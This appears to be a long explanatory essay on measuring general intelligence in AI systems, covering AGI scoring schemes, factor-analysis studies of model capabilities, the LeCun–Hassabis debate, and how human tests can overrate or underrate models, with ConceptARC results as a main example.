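- **An obvious error does not disprove general intelligence.** Researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that people see no difference, but an image classifier gives it an absurd label. Critics such as Gary Marcus, who later co-wrote the AGI definition, took such failures as evidence that the systems' grasp of concepts was superficial. But Andrew Ilyas and colleagues showed in 2019 that classifiers respond consistently to features of the image that people can't see. People have blind spots too, and nobody thinks that optical illusions prove a lack of general intelligence.
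- **A high IQ score does not prove general intelligence.** Language models can score above the human average on IQ tests. In people, the puzzles on these tests may go with a broader set of abilities, but a machine can be good at the puzzles without having the rest.

Both lessons are about drawing conclusions from very little evidence, so neither is a reason to excuse a system that keeps failing at the same ordinary task. A hospital that uses an image classifier needs to know how often it misses a tumour, whether or not its mistakes are like a doctor's.

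### One strange system, several results

Imagine an AI system that runs a large port. It is unlike a person in several ways:

- **Senses:** It has cameras and laser sensors (LiDAR), but it can't hear.
- **Body:** It controls cranes, gates and trucks all over the port, so it has no single body.
- **Copies:** It runs as 400 copies of one model, each of which deals with one ship, crane or customs form.
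- **Memory:** The model itself never changes. Each copy writes notes in a shared database, and the other copies can read them a second later.
- **Errors:** It drafts excellent contracts, but it sometimes records a container of engines as fruit because somebody has stuck a picture of a banana on the door.

Suppose that it gets these results on the AGI score:

| Domain | Points out of 10 | Reason for missing points |
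|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 10 | |
| Reading and writing | 10 | |
| Mathematics | 10 | |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 10 | |
| Working memory | 6 | It can't do the tasks that involve sound |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | The testers disconnect the database |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 6 | It makes up facts without the database |
| Visual processing | 5 | It is poor at video and easily misled by stickers |
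| Auditory processing | 0 | It can't hear |
| Speed | 5 | It is slow with images |
| **Total** | **62%** | |

The system loses 14 points because it is deaf. It gets no points for its LiDAR, because Hendrycks and colleagues want to test the mind and not the quality of its "actuators or sensors". Leaving the database connected could raise the total to 72% through memory storage alone, but they regard such aids as capability contortions, in which a system uses one ability to make up for the lack of another. Having 400 copies doesn't raise the score either if the testers time only one of them. If a customs form takes six minutes, one copy completes ten an hour, and all 400 complete 4,000.

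The DeepMind framework would treat the database differently. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing a system as a whole, with its built-in tools, so the port system might do very well on memory. They admit the awkward consequence that a model seems to become more intelligent when someone builds better software around it. The port system would probably still fall below the human median in perception, because it can't hear, and perhaps in social cognition, because it can't follow a spoken argument. Its LiDAR would not raise its score here either. Burnell and colleagues would expect a system with such weaknesses to struggle in at least some real situations. That is a fair prediction for a telephone helpline, but it is little help in judging how well the system runs a port.

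The score on a test of learning efficiency depends on whose actions count. Suppose people complete a level of an ARC-AGI-3 game in 10 actions. 400 copies of an AI system each try five actions in separate runs of the game and write down what happened. Another copy reads the notes and completes the level in 10 actions. If only that copy's actions count, the system scores 100%. If all the copies' actions count, the system has used 2,010, far more than the 50 at which the tester stops the run. This ambiguity doesn't arise for a person, who plays one game at a time.

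The system's universal intelligence depends on the reference machine, the theoretical computer used to set the weight of each environment. If that machine has a built-in command for producing speech, environments with spoken instructions count for more, so the system scores lower. A built-in command for maps of distances would raise its score instead.

### A person on the machine's test

Now suppose that the port system's developers write the test. They list ten things that their system does well, make each worth 10 points, and set full marks at its own level. A well-educated adult might score as follows:

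| Domain | A person's points out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Measuring distances by laser | 0 |
| Holding a 500-page file in mind | 0 |
| Reading a manual in a few seconds | 0 |
| Passing on a new skill to 400 others at once | 0 |
| Working on many tasks at the same time | 1 |
| Multiplying long numbers without paper | 1 |
| Knowing many professions and languages | 2 |
| Keeping a skill for years without practice | 3 |
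| Writing clearly | 8 |
| Solving unfamiliar problems | 8 |
| **Total** | **23%** |

This person runs a household, raises children and makes friends, but none of this is on the list. Concluding that they are only 23% of the way to general intelligence would be absurd. The AGI score could underrate a strange AI system in the same way.

The AGI score also counts hearing more than once, which weakens a possible objection that the developers rigged the test by counting speed several times under different names.

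The two lists overlap. Solving unfamiliar problems and writing appear on both, and the person and the machine do well at each. An ability that would appear on lists drawn from very different minds is a better candidate for part of general intelligence than laser vision or a sense of rhythm. This is weak evidence, though, because there are only two lists and the port system learned to write from people.

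### LeCun and Hassabis on whether people are general

The AI researcher Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award, denies that humans have general intelligence. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that he said on a podcast that human intelligence is highly specialised and its generality is "simply an illusion".

He developed this view with three co-authors in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026), which argues that evolution adapted people to the tasks that mattered for their survival. People find walking across a cluttered room easy and chess hard, although chess is much easier for a computer. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but an ordinary computer can beat him, so the paper concludes that he is good at chess only by comparison with other people.

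Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied in December 2025 that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but argued that the brain's architecture can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He also found it more remarkable that people invented chess than that they play it imperfectly, since their brains evolved for hunting and gathering.

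Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people always have limited time and memory, and that within those limits they can handle only a tiny part of all possible problems. The researchers say people feel general because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

Hassabis and LeCun disagree more about the meaning of "general" than about the facts. Hassabis counts what a person could do with unlimited time, while LeCun counts what a person can do in an actual game of chess. A person with pencil and paper could follow a chess program step by step, but a million positions would take almost two years at one a minute without a break. Ability without limits is a poor way to tell minds apart, because an old home computer can also run any program if it has enough memory and time. Hassabis's point about invention is better, because people did learn physics, law and programming, and evolution can't have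 prepared them for each of these specifically. A chess computer lacks this kind of breadth, but even human breadth is limited to problems that people can notice and care about.

Goldfeder and colleagues would replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", meaning AI that can learn to outperform people at any task people can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't. They measure it by how quickly a system learns. They don't want one system to do everything, because they expect a system that specialises in predicting protein structures to beat one that also has to fold laundry.

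Goldfeder and colleagues' proposal still requires weighting tasks. One system might learn chemistry in an hour and take a month to learn to fold shirts, while another does the reverse. To say which adapts faster overall, we have to decide how much each task matters, and the proposal leaves open what makes a task useful. Although Goldfeder and colleagues criticise human-centred definitions, their own still refers to people, since it requires a system to be able to learn to outperform humans at any task humans can do.

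### Measuring generality instead of intelligence

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, would stop asking how intelligent a model is and ask how broadly and reliably it performs. They separate three assumptions behind tests of machine intelligence:

- **Generality:** a system should do well on many kinds of task.
- **Stability:** there is a fixed set of tasks that is worth testing.
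- **Realism:** intelligence is a real property that explains success on the tasks.

They keep generality and drop the other two. They cite the AGI score as an attempt to find a fixed set of tasks, and object that such sets become less relevant as models master them. They also reject realism, arguing that overlap between tasks could explain why models that do well on one task tend to do well on others, much as sampling theory explains the *g* factor in people.

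To illustrate the distinction, Dhar and colleagues imagine three engineers who each build a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. The first trains the robot for all three games, and it learns to switch between them. The second assumes that only handball and badminton matter, and the robot fails at polo. The third looks for a single "athletic intelligence" behind all three, but the games' demands are incompatible. The example is clear, but it is not evidence, because Dhar and colleagues decide how each robot turns out.

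Critics of a single standard have some evidence that intelligence tests predict little beyond what they test. Models that do better on the ARC puzzles do not necessarily rank higher on LMArena, where people choose between models' answers. A puzzle score is therefore a poor guide to which answers people prefer, although people may prefer an answer for its style.

In their definition, a model's generality is its expected performance on a task drawn from Q, the mix of tasks that matters. They add that an average can hide important differences, so testers should also look at how success changes with difficulty. They write ψ(h) for the share of tasks of difficulty h that a model solves, and measure how widely its successes spread:

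S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² ψ(h) dh

Here h̄ is the average difficulty at which the model succeeds. A small spread S means that the model solves tasks up to a certain difficulty and fails beyond it, which makes it predictable. They take 1/S as a direct measure of generality.

Suppose that difficulty runs evenly from 0 to 8:

| Model | Average success | 1/S |
|---|---|---|
| A solves everything up to 4 and nothing harder | 50% | 0.43 |
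| B solves half the tasks at every level | 50% | 0.22 |
| C solves everything | 100% | 0.15 |

A and B have the same average success, but A is more predictable, and 1/S correctly ranks it higher. However, C does at least as well as the others at every level of difficulty and still has the lowest 1/S, because its successes cover the widest range of difficulty. The formula is therefore useful only for comparing models with similar average success.

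Replacing "intelligence" with "generality" also doesn't remove the need for weights, because Q is a weighting. If half the tasks in Q are programming tasks, a good programmer will look very general. Dhar and colleagues ask for a diverse and representative sample of tasks, but someone has to decide what the sample should represent.

### What an index with public weights can do

An arbitrary index can still be useful if everyone knows how it works. The decathlon combines ten athletic events using a table of points, and another table might have produced some different champions. But the table is public and applies to every athlete, so their scores are comparable even if the points don't measure a single quantity of athletic ability.

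The same defence works for the AGI score, because its weights are public and readers can check how much a ranking depends on them. The port system scores 62% and GPT-5 scores 57%. The port system does at least as well in every domain except hearing, where it scores 0 points and GPT-5 scores 6. GPT-5 comes out ahead if hearing counts for more than about 17% of the total and the other nine domains share the rest equally. Users can choose weights that suit their work, so a telephone helpline can give hearing much more weight than a port does.

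Chilson and Schwitzgebel could accept such an index, because they deny only that its weights can be neutral. They would object to treating a score of 62% as the amount of intelligence in the system.

Testers should publish other choices besides the weights. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the AGI definition doesn't state whether performing when prompted is enough, and recommends making this explicit. Testers of the port system would also have to state whether they connected its database and how many copies they tested. The equivalent rules for testing a person are so familiar that examiners hardly need to explain them.

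## Do AI abilities group together as human abilities do?

CHC theory describes how abilities group together in people. If AI models' scores group in the same way, the theory is a natural guide to testing them, because testers could use a few tasks from each group to predict roughly how a model would do on the rest. If the scores group differently, a human category such as mathematics might combine skills that are barely related in a machine, or two categories might count the same machine ability twice.

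The AGI score depends only partly on whether AI abilities group together as human abilities do. A tester can check whether a system can do calculus without knowing which other abilities tend to accompany it. But giving each of ten domains 10% of the score assumes that those domains are a sensible way to divide a machine's abilities.

To find out how AI abilities group, researchers treat each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test, then run a factor analysis, as psychologists do with human test scores.

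### Studies of models from 2020 to 2025

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed the results of 29 language models on 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. Three factors accounted for 82% of the variation in scores, and the researchers interpreted them as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next word of a text).

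The three factors only partly match the way human abilities group. Reading tasks grouped together, as they do in people, but CHC theory has no ability for predicting the next word. It also places deduction and induction together under fluid reasoning, whereas the two deduction tasks were only weakly related to the reasoning factor. Models with extra training in following instructions tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) and worse at language modelling (−0.50). These results are uncertain because there were almost as many tasks as models. The three factors also fit the data poorly, scoring 0.70 on an index for which researchers usually want at least 0.90.

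Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, tested the CHC map. They took 591 models from a public leaderboard and sorted 12 tests into four CHC abilities: fluid reasoning, mathematical knowledge, specialised knowledge, and reading and writing. They expected a general factor with these four beneath it, but the calculation gave two of the four a negative variance, which is impossible. The data instead fit a general factor that accounted for 66% of the differences in scores, plus one smaller factor for knowledge and reading combined.

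This is weaker evidence against CHC theory than it seems. Knowledge and reading are hard to separate in people too, and Ilić and Gignac cite a study of 6,701 schoolchildren in which the two correlated at 0.91. The tests Ilić and Gignac used also fit the categories poorly. Two of the three fluid reasoning tests were made up of mathematics problems, and two of the three reading tests came from history exams.

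Scores on the 12 tests had an average correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for typical mental tests in people. This is partly because models don't get tired and can take very long tests, on which luck affects scores less. One test had 10,042 questions. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63, still higher than in people.

Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, explain benchmark scores by a few underlying capabilities and examine which of these influence the others. They report that general problem solving influences instruction following, which in turn influences mathematical reasoning. The CHC map has no broad ability for following instructions, and it places its broad abilities side by side rather than in a causal order.

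### Studies published in 2026

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) covers 156 language models and ten widely used benchmarks. One factor accounted for 75% of the differences in scores, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on that factor.

A result like this is the best justification for summing up a model in one number, as the research institute Epoch AI does with its Capabilities Index, which it fits to results on many benchmarks. If one factor accounts for most of the differences between models, one number loses little information on average. It can still mislead about a particular task. On a benchmark with a loading of 0.76, for example, the factor accounts for only 58% of the differences between models. Scores may also correlate across benchmarks because the benchmarks resemble one another. The paper itself draws this conclusion and recommends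 testing more basic cognitive abilities.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, asks whether the general factor changes over time. He collected published scores for 39 models released from 2019 to 2025, though only 19 had results on all five of his main benchmarks. As his equivalent of *g*, he used the first principal component, the weighted sum of scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. It captured 90% of the variation, compared with about 20% if scores on the five benchmarks were uncorrelated.

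He then looked at each period separately, using four benchmarks:

| Period | Models | Share captured by the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

The last period begins with the first reasoning models. Krakauer suggests that models have started to specialise, but he acknowledges that four models are far too few to confirm this. Another possible explanation is that when most models score close to 100% on a benchmark, the remaining differences are small and partly luck, so correlations fall even if models have not specialised. The 75% for 156 models suggests that the general factor is still strong.

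After Krakauer removed the effect of release date, school mathematics correlated most strongly with programming (0.90), and competition mathematics with graduate-level science (0.86). School mathematics and graduate-level science correlated at only 0.47. The AGI score puts both kinds of mathematics in one domain, but in these 19 models each kind correlated more strongly with another subject than with the other kind of mathematics.

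Another of his arguments for specialisation is weaker. When he subtracts the general component, most of the remaining correlations are negative, averaging −0.24, but arithmetic almost guarantees this. The component weights the five benchmarks nearly equally, so the remainders of each model's scores must add up to about zero, and a positive remainder on one benchmark requires negative ones elsewhere. Five such remainders that vary by similar amounts correlate at −0.25 on average, whatever the models are like.

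*From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) analyses 858 individual questions from six benchmarks. It finds three factors, which it labels quantitative reasoning, procedural common sense and resistance to misconceptions. Each factor is strongest in questions from one benchmark. Those questions share a format and style as well as a subject, so the factors may partly reflect how the benchmarks present their questions. The method also tends to spread a general factor over several specific ones, so this result doesn't contradict the studies that found a general factor.

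None of these studies recovered the broad abilities of CHC theory from the scores of AI models. But they relied mostly on text benchmarks, and Ilić and Gignac had no tests of visual processing, short-term memory or speed. Wendy Johnson's remark that factor analysis returns only what researchers put into it applies here too. For now, testers can use CHC theory to choose what to test, but a model's good result on one task in a CHC category does not yet reliably predict its results on the others.

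### Does the general factor just measure size?

Braking and comfort may correlate across cars only because expensive cars are better at both. For language models, the equivalent of price is training compute, the amount of calculation used to train them.

In an Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) argues that the general factor is a stand-in for model size, measured by the number of parameters (the values set during training). Across 4,395 models and 19 tasks, such as spotting sarcasm and keeping track of shuffled objects, one factor accounted for 72% of what the tasks had in common. Size accounted for 47% of the differences between models on that factor.

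Kearns's results support a weaker conclusion, that size explains only part of the correlation between tasks. If two tasks had only size in common, their correlation would be at most the product of their correlations with size. Size accounted for no more than 52% of the differences on any task, so no pair should then correlate at much above 0.52. But the average pair correlated at 0.64, and the average was still 0.48 after Kearns removed the effect of size.

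Kearns also reports that the dominant factor splits into three, of 41%, 36% and 14%, when his statistical model includes size. But he also converted the scores to a scale on which going from 98% to 99% counts for much more than going from 50% to 51%, and this conversion alone produced almost the same split, with 41%, 37% and 14%. The dominance of one factor therefore depends partly on the scale of the scores, and the split doesn't show that the factor was really size.

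The number of parameters is only a rough guide to compute, which also depends on how much text a model trains on. Removing the effect of compute might therefore lower the correlations further. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between the general factor and the number of parameters, but they didn't have training details for enough models to go beyond parameter counts.

Time has a similar effect. Later models are better than early ones at nearly everything, so all scores rise together. When Krakauer controlled for release date, his first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%.

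Models are also not independent of one another, whereas the people in a psychological study usually are. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models, many of them slight variations on others, and left out 85%. They got similar results with larger samples of 1,599 and 2,415, so near-copies can't be the whole explanation. But models that look distinct may still share a base model, which is a general model that different developers adapt. A good base model can make all the models built on it good at many things, so Jin and colleagues control for it. Even unrelated base models are trained on much the same internet text, and companies work to raise their scores on the same well-known benchmarks. Kearns adds that companies may release only the models that do well in internal tests.

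All these influences probably strengthen the general factor, but they don't prove that models have no general ability. More compute could improve many abilities separately, as a more expensive car has both better brakes and better seats. It could also improve one ability that all the others depend on. The correlations could look the same in both cases.

### How separate abilities can produce a general factor

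In 2016 Kristóf Kovacs and Andrew Conway, a co-author of the 2023 study by Burnell and colleagues, proposed process overlap theory. Like the sampling theory of *g*, it explains the correlations between test scores by processes that the tests share, but it emphasizes the processes that control attention, which many kinds of test require. A weakness in one of these processes limits a person's performance on every test that requires it.

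A simplified version for language models might involve three skills: understanding long questions, keeping track of steps, and giving answers in the required format. Suppose that the skills are unrelated across models and vary equally, and that each of three tests needs two of them:

| Test | Long questions | Steps | Format |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | Yes | | Yes |
| Word problems | Yes | Yes | |
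| Programming | | Yes | Yes |

Suitable test scores can produce a general factor even when no single skill is common to all the tests. For example, three tests might each use a different pair of three independent skills that vary equally. If each score is the sum of its two skills, any two tests share one skill and correlate at 0.5. A factor analysis would then find a general factor with a loading of 0.71 on each test, accounting for half of the variance in scores.

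Mutualism, the theory that abilities help one another to grow, leads to the same result in another way. In the model that van der Maas and colleagues published in 2006, each ability ends up at its own limit plus a contribution from the others. With two abilities and a contribution of one half, this gives

x₁ = K₁ + ½x₂

x₂ = K₂ + ½x₁

where K₁ and K₂ are the limits. If the limits are 6 and 3, the abilities reach 10 and 8. Each has lifted the other, and the weaker one has gained more. If the two limits are unrelated and vary equally across a population, the abilities still correlate at 0.8.

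Something similar could happen while a language model trains. Learning to read program code might help it follow arguments, and vice versa. Researchers could look for this by testing the same model at many points during training, since final scores alone can't show whether one ability helped another develop.

### What a factor says about one model

Suppose that four companies each sell a bundle of three programs: a translator, a calculator and a chess engine. The programs in a bundle share no code, but richer companies make better programs. The (invented) scores are:

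| Company | Translation | Arithmetic | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| B | 40 | 50 | 30 |
| C | 60 | 70 | 50 |
| D | 80 | 90 | 70 |

Every correlation is exactly 1, so one factor accounts for all the differences between the bundles. But no bundle contains a general ability. If someone deleted D's chess engine, D would translate as well as before.

Conversely, a hundred identical copies of a system that uses a single mechanism for all three tasks would produce no general factor, because their scores would differ only by luck. To learn how one system works, researchers have to look inside it or change it.

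In *Can the g Factor Play a Role in Artificial General Intelligence Research?* (2018), Serpico and Frixione accept *g* as a summary of test scores, but point out that many neuroscientists doubt that the brain has a matching mechanism. They therefore object to using *g* as a blueprint for AGI, and warn that giving a machine one general-purpose mechanism may be the wrong way to reproduce human intelligence.

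Their warning about *g* still holds, although they wrote before the current language models. One network with one training method now does well at a great variety of tasks, but a single training method can produce many separate abilities, as a single school can teach both French and chemistry. The warning gives no reason, however, to expect general training methods to fail.

### Intelligence or achievement?

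Ilić and Gignac call their factor "artificial general ability" because it might reflect achievement, meaning what models have learned in training, more than intelligence. They leave the question open, although Krakauer cites them as having decided in favour of achievement.

The results may reflect achievement because most of their tests cover school subjects and professional knowledge, which a model can learn from text. They mention that in 2011, after IBM's Watson won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, the psychologist Douglas Detterman proposed a challenge in which experts would write a new set of IQ tests for a machine. In the easier version, programmers could supply data and algorithms after seeing what the tests required. In the harder version, the machine could use only the programs it already had.

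Ilić and Gignac think language models may partly meet the harder version, because developers aren't supposed to train them on the benchmarks. A model that learns history from ordinary text and then answers new questions about it has done more than look up stored answers. But Ilić and Gignac also note that models often fail to apply what they have learned to new situations, and make mistakes that people with fairly low ability would avoid.

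The word "general" causes some of the confusion. Gignac had earlier proposed using "AGI" to mean the positive correlations themselves, at any level of ability. By that definition, a group of models that do badly on most tests could show AGI, as long as the models that do better on one test also tend to do better on the others. Hendrycks and colleagues use "AGI" to mean a level of breadth that a single system reaches, so a strong general factor is not evidence that any model is close to 100% on their AGI score.

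Testing models on unfamiliar tasks could help show whether the general factor reflects intelligence or achievement. Researchers would need many models with similar training compute and knowledge but different scores on the factor. If the higher-scoring models also learned new kinds of task faster, the factor would reflect something more like intelligence. If their advantage disappeared outside the subjects they had trained on, the factor would be better described as achievement.

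Whether the factor comes from one mechanism is a separate question that requires experiments on the models themselves. Kearns suggests intervening in the circuits that seem to produce particular abilities. If weakening one circuit lowered the scores in history, logic and programming together, that would be some evidence for a general mechanism. If each circuit affected only one kind of task, that would support Serpico and Frixione. A drop in every score wouldn't be enough to establish a general mechanism, because disabling anything the whole model needs to run would have the same effect. Researchers would also have to show that the circuit works better in strong models than in weak ones, and that this difference accounts for the gap in their scores.

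## Does a human test measure the same ability in an AI system?

In a common memory test, an examiner reads out a list of digits and the test-taker repeats them backwards. Someone who can do this with nine digits has an unusually good working memory. A language model might manage fifty, but the whole list stays in its input while it answers, so it is more like a person reading the digits from a card. The model's score may therefore reflect little more than careful reading, rather than the memory the test measures in people.

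Tests designed for people can also underrate a model. A model might work out the rule behind a picture puzzle but give the wrong answer because it miscounted the squares. Testers who see only the final scores can't tell a misleading pass or fail from a genuine one.

### Performance and competence

Psychologists distinguish performance, what someone does on a test, from competence, the ability the test should reveal. A student who cheats can perform well without competence, and a competent student who panics can perform badly. In 2020 the psychologist Chaz Firestone applied this distinction to comparisons between people and machines. Millière and Rathkopf (2024) build on his work in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*. They define competence as a system's computational capacity to succeed at a task under ideal conditions, a definition that does not assume a machine knows things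 as people do.

"Ideal conditions" must have limits, or almost any computer would count as competent at almost everything. The definition is useful if the ideal conditions are ones testers could provide, such as clear instructions and enough time.

Millière and Rathkopf think that AI researchers apply the distinction unevenly. Researchers often suspect that a model passed a test without having the ability, but they rarely ask whether it failed despite having it. The two philosophers describe two forms of anthropocentric bias:

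- **Auxiliary oversight** is the assumption that a model that fails a test must lack the ability. It ignores other possible causes, such as confusing instructions.
- **Mechanistic chauvinism** is the assumption that a model lacks a real ability if it gets its answers in a different way from people, however well it does.

### Right answers by another route

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) looked for cases in which models passed a test without the ability it was meant to measure. They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles in the same format as Chollet's ARC but simpler. Each puzzle is about one basic concept, such as "inside and outside" or "above and below".

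The researchers asked three reasoning models for the completed grid and for the rule in words. They sorted the rules by whether they captured the intended idea, fitted the examples in some other way, or didn't fit the examples.

In one puzzle, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. Claude Sonnet 4 stated this rule. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the shapes by size, then by the digit that represents their colour, and removing the first two. Its rule fitted all the examples by coincidence but gave the wrong answer for the new grid. The text version of the puzzles gives each colour an arbitrary digit from 0 to 9, so the order of the digits has nothing to do with the concept.

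The table gives the results for models that could run Python code. The rule columns include cases where a model stated the intended rule but got the grid wrong.

| | Correct grid (text) | Intended rule (text) | Correct grid (images) | Intended rule (images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 57.3% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 46.0% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 57.5% | 6.9% | 14.4% |
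| People | – | – | 73% | at least 54% |

Given the puzzles as text, o3 solved slightly more than people did with images, but it stated the intended rule for only 57% of them. Claude's accuracy was 21 percentage points lower than o3's, but Claude stated the intended rule just as often. These results therefore don't show that o3 was much better at finding the concepts, despite its higher accuracy.

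With images, by contrast, accuracy understated how often the models found the intended rule. All three found the rule more often than they produced the correct grid, and Gemini found it four times as often. The models often misjudged the size of the grid or put objects in slightly the wrong place, so their poor scores were partly due to poor vision.

#### How strong is the comparison with people?

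On the text version, 27% of o3's correct answers, 28% of Gemini's and 19% of Claude's came with an unintended or incorrect rule. For people, the figure was 7%, but the researchers couldn't classify the rules for another 19% of people's correct answers. If all of those rules were unintended or incorrect, the human figure would be 26%, about the same as o3's. That is unlikely, but the possibility makes the size of the gap uncertain.

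People saw the puzzles as images, so they could not use the digits as a shortcut. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested people on the text version. Their main conclusion doesn't depend on the comparison with people, because the rules the models stated show that a correct grid does not prove the intended reasoning.

Even the claim that o3 did better than people depends on how human scores are counted. The 73% figure for people counts only their first attempts. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) cites 91% for people and 25% for GPT-4 on the same puzzles. The higher human figure probably allows for more attempts, and o3 would be well below it.

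A stated rule may also differ from the process that produced the answer. Beger and colleagues checked whether each grid matched the rule that came with it, and more than 90% did. This is good evidence that the rules are informative, but it doesn't rule out such a difference. The researchers also ran 48 of the puzzle grids three times, and a model's rule fell into the same group every time in only about 55% of cases. The percentages for a model are therefore more reliable than any claim about how it solves a particular puzzle.

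#### Changing the symbols

If the digits are arbitrary, replacing them with other symbols should make no difference. Beger and colleagues tried this with a newer model, GPT-5.2, by writing "!" for 0, "?" for 1 and so on. Its accuracy, averaged over two runs, fell from 79% to 65% on ARC-AGI-1 and from 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2. They suspect the model had trained on so many ARC puzzles that it became too dependent on the usual digits.

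But GPT-5.2 may also read a grid of punctuation marks less accurately, in which case the lower score would understate its reasoning ability. Researchers could test this by asking the model to copy grids written both ways. If it also made more mistakes when copying the symbols, reading would be at least part of the problem.

#### Ten grids for each rule

A model can get one grid right by luck, so *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) introduced 1,600 new puzzles about the same concepts, with ten test grids per puzzle. The best openly available model in the study completed 63% of the grids, but no model got all ten right in more than 24% of the puzzles.

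A model would get all ten grids right in about 63% of the puzzles if it understood each rule either perfectly or not at all, and in only about 1% if its successes were scattered at random. The real result lies between the two. The models may have found rules that work only some of the time, or found the right rule and made mistakes applying it. Both probably happen, since Claude gave the intended rule with nearly 30% of its wrong grids in the earlier study.

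Mondorf and colleagues also looked at how the models represent the puzzles internally. Puzzles that require the same operation, such as moving or recolouring an object, had similar representations even when their rules were otherwise very different. The models did not group the puzzles mainly by concepts such as "inside and outside", although a person who labelled the puzzles recognised the intended concept in 97% of them. The models seem to have formed stable abstractions that differ from the ones the test's designers intended.

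### When is a different route good enough?

Millière and Rathkopf compare two imaginary systems that do addition. One looks up each sum in a huge table of memorised answers, so it fails on any sum that isn't in the table. The other has learned a general method that differs from ours. Only the first lacks the ability to add, because that ability depends on how widely a method works, not on how closely it resembles a human one.

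This is the right test for the rules in the ConceptARC study. Beger and colleagues don't regard a rule as wrong merely because it is unintended. In a puzzle about overlapping shapes, Claude identified the bottom shape as the one that fills the smallest share of the box around it. This rule is a shortcut because it works for every grid in that puzzle but would fail whenever the bottom shape was solid.

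Another of their examples is less clear. In a puzzle about inside and outside, Gemini erased magenta cells that touched an empty area connected to the edge of the grid. Beger and colleagues list this rule as unintended because it checks neighbouring cells instead of recognising a container. But an empty area connected to the edge is outside every closed shape, so the idea behind the rule was fairly general. The rule itself was not quite general enough, because it would leave the centre of a large magenta square in place, where the cell touches no empty area.

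Another reason Beger and colleagues care about human concepts is that people need to understand an AI system's explanations to work with it. This is a good reason to want systems that use our concepts, but it doesn't show that a system without them can't reason.

### Wrong answers for an outside reason

In the sentence "The dogs that the girl that the teachers like feeds are hungry", the verb "are" belongs to "dogs", nine words earlier. In 2022 Yair Lakretz and colleagues reported that people handled such nested sentences better than language models did. Andrew Lampinen then pointed out that the people in the comparison had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. He gave the models prompts with a few examples. According to Millière and Rathkopf, the models then did as well as people or better, even on sentences with more levels of nesting than the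 people had faced.

Lampinen's result shows that the original comparison was unfair, but not that people and models learn equally fast. Matching the test conditions doesn't equalize prior experience, and a model has been trained on an enormous amount of text before it sees those examples.

Punctuation alone can affect a score. In the ConceptARC study, a grid counted as correct only if it was in the requested format. When Beger and colleagues also accepted grids with extra brackets or commas, Claude's accuracy on the text version without Python rose from 60.2% to 72.5%. The higher figure is the better measure of abstract reasoning, while the lower one is more useful for testing whether a system can follow instructions exactly.

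The wording of a question can matter too. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank tested models' grammar by asking which of two sentences was better, such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied", and by directly measuring which one the model gave a higher probability. Models often did better on the direct measure. Explaining a judgement about grammar is a separate skill from having good grammar, even for people who speak their first language fluently.

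Millière and Rathkopf describe two other causes of failure that have nothing to do with the wording of a task:

- **Too little computation.** A model may fail when it has to answer at once and succeed when it can write out intermediate steps. A person who can't do a long sum mentally may likewise manage it with pen and paper.
- **Interference.** Small networks that learn a kind of clock arithmetic can develop a general method while still using answers they memorised earlier. The memorised answers get in the way, so the network does badly on new sums until further training removes them.

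#### What belongs to the ability?

It can be hard to tell which demands of a test are separate from the ability it is meant to measure. Taylor Webb and colleagues gave models analogies made of letters. For example, if ABC becomes ABE, then MNO becomes MNQ, because the last letter moves forward two places. The models did as well as the average person or better. When Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell rearranged the alphabet, the models did worse, and Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb's group replied that the new version required counting positions in an unfamiliar alphabet, and that models were bad at counting without a tool.

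Both sides could be partly right. If a model solves the puzzles once it has a tool for counting, counting was an obstacle. But a tester who removes every step that is difficult for a model may end up with a much easier test. The tester could reasonably give the model a numbered alphabet, but telling it that the last letter moves two places would give away the analogy.

#### Lessons from animals

Researchers who study animals have long faced the same problem. In the mirror test, they put a visible mark on an animal's body and watch whether it uses a mirror to find the mark. Animals that try to remove the mark seem to recognise themselves. But Millière and Rathkopf note that an animal may recognise itself and not care about the mark. Similarly, a rat may fail a visual test but do well when the same problem uses odours.

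Animal researchers try to make comparisons "species-fair" by placing similar demands on each species in a form that suits it. For an AI model, this might mean presenting a puzzle as text instead of an image, or measuring a probability instead of asking a question. Changing the format can create new shortcuts, as the digits in ConceptARC did, so testers should check the new version as carefully as the old one.

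### Errors that people would not make

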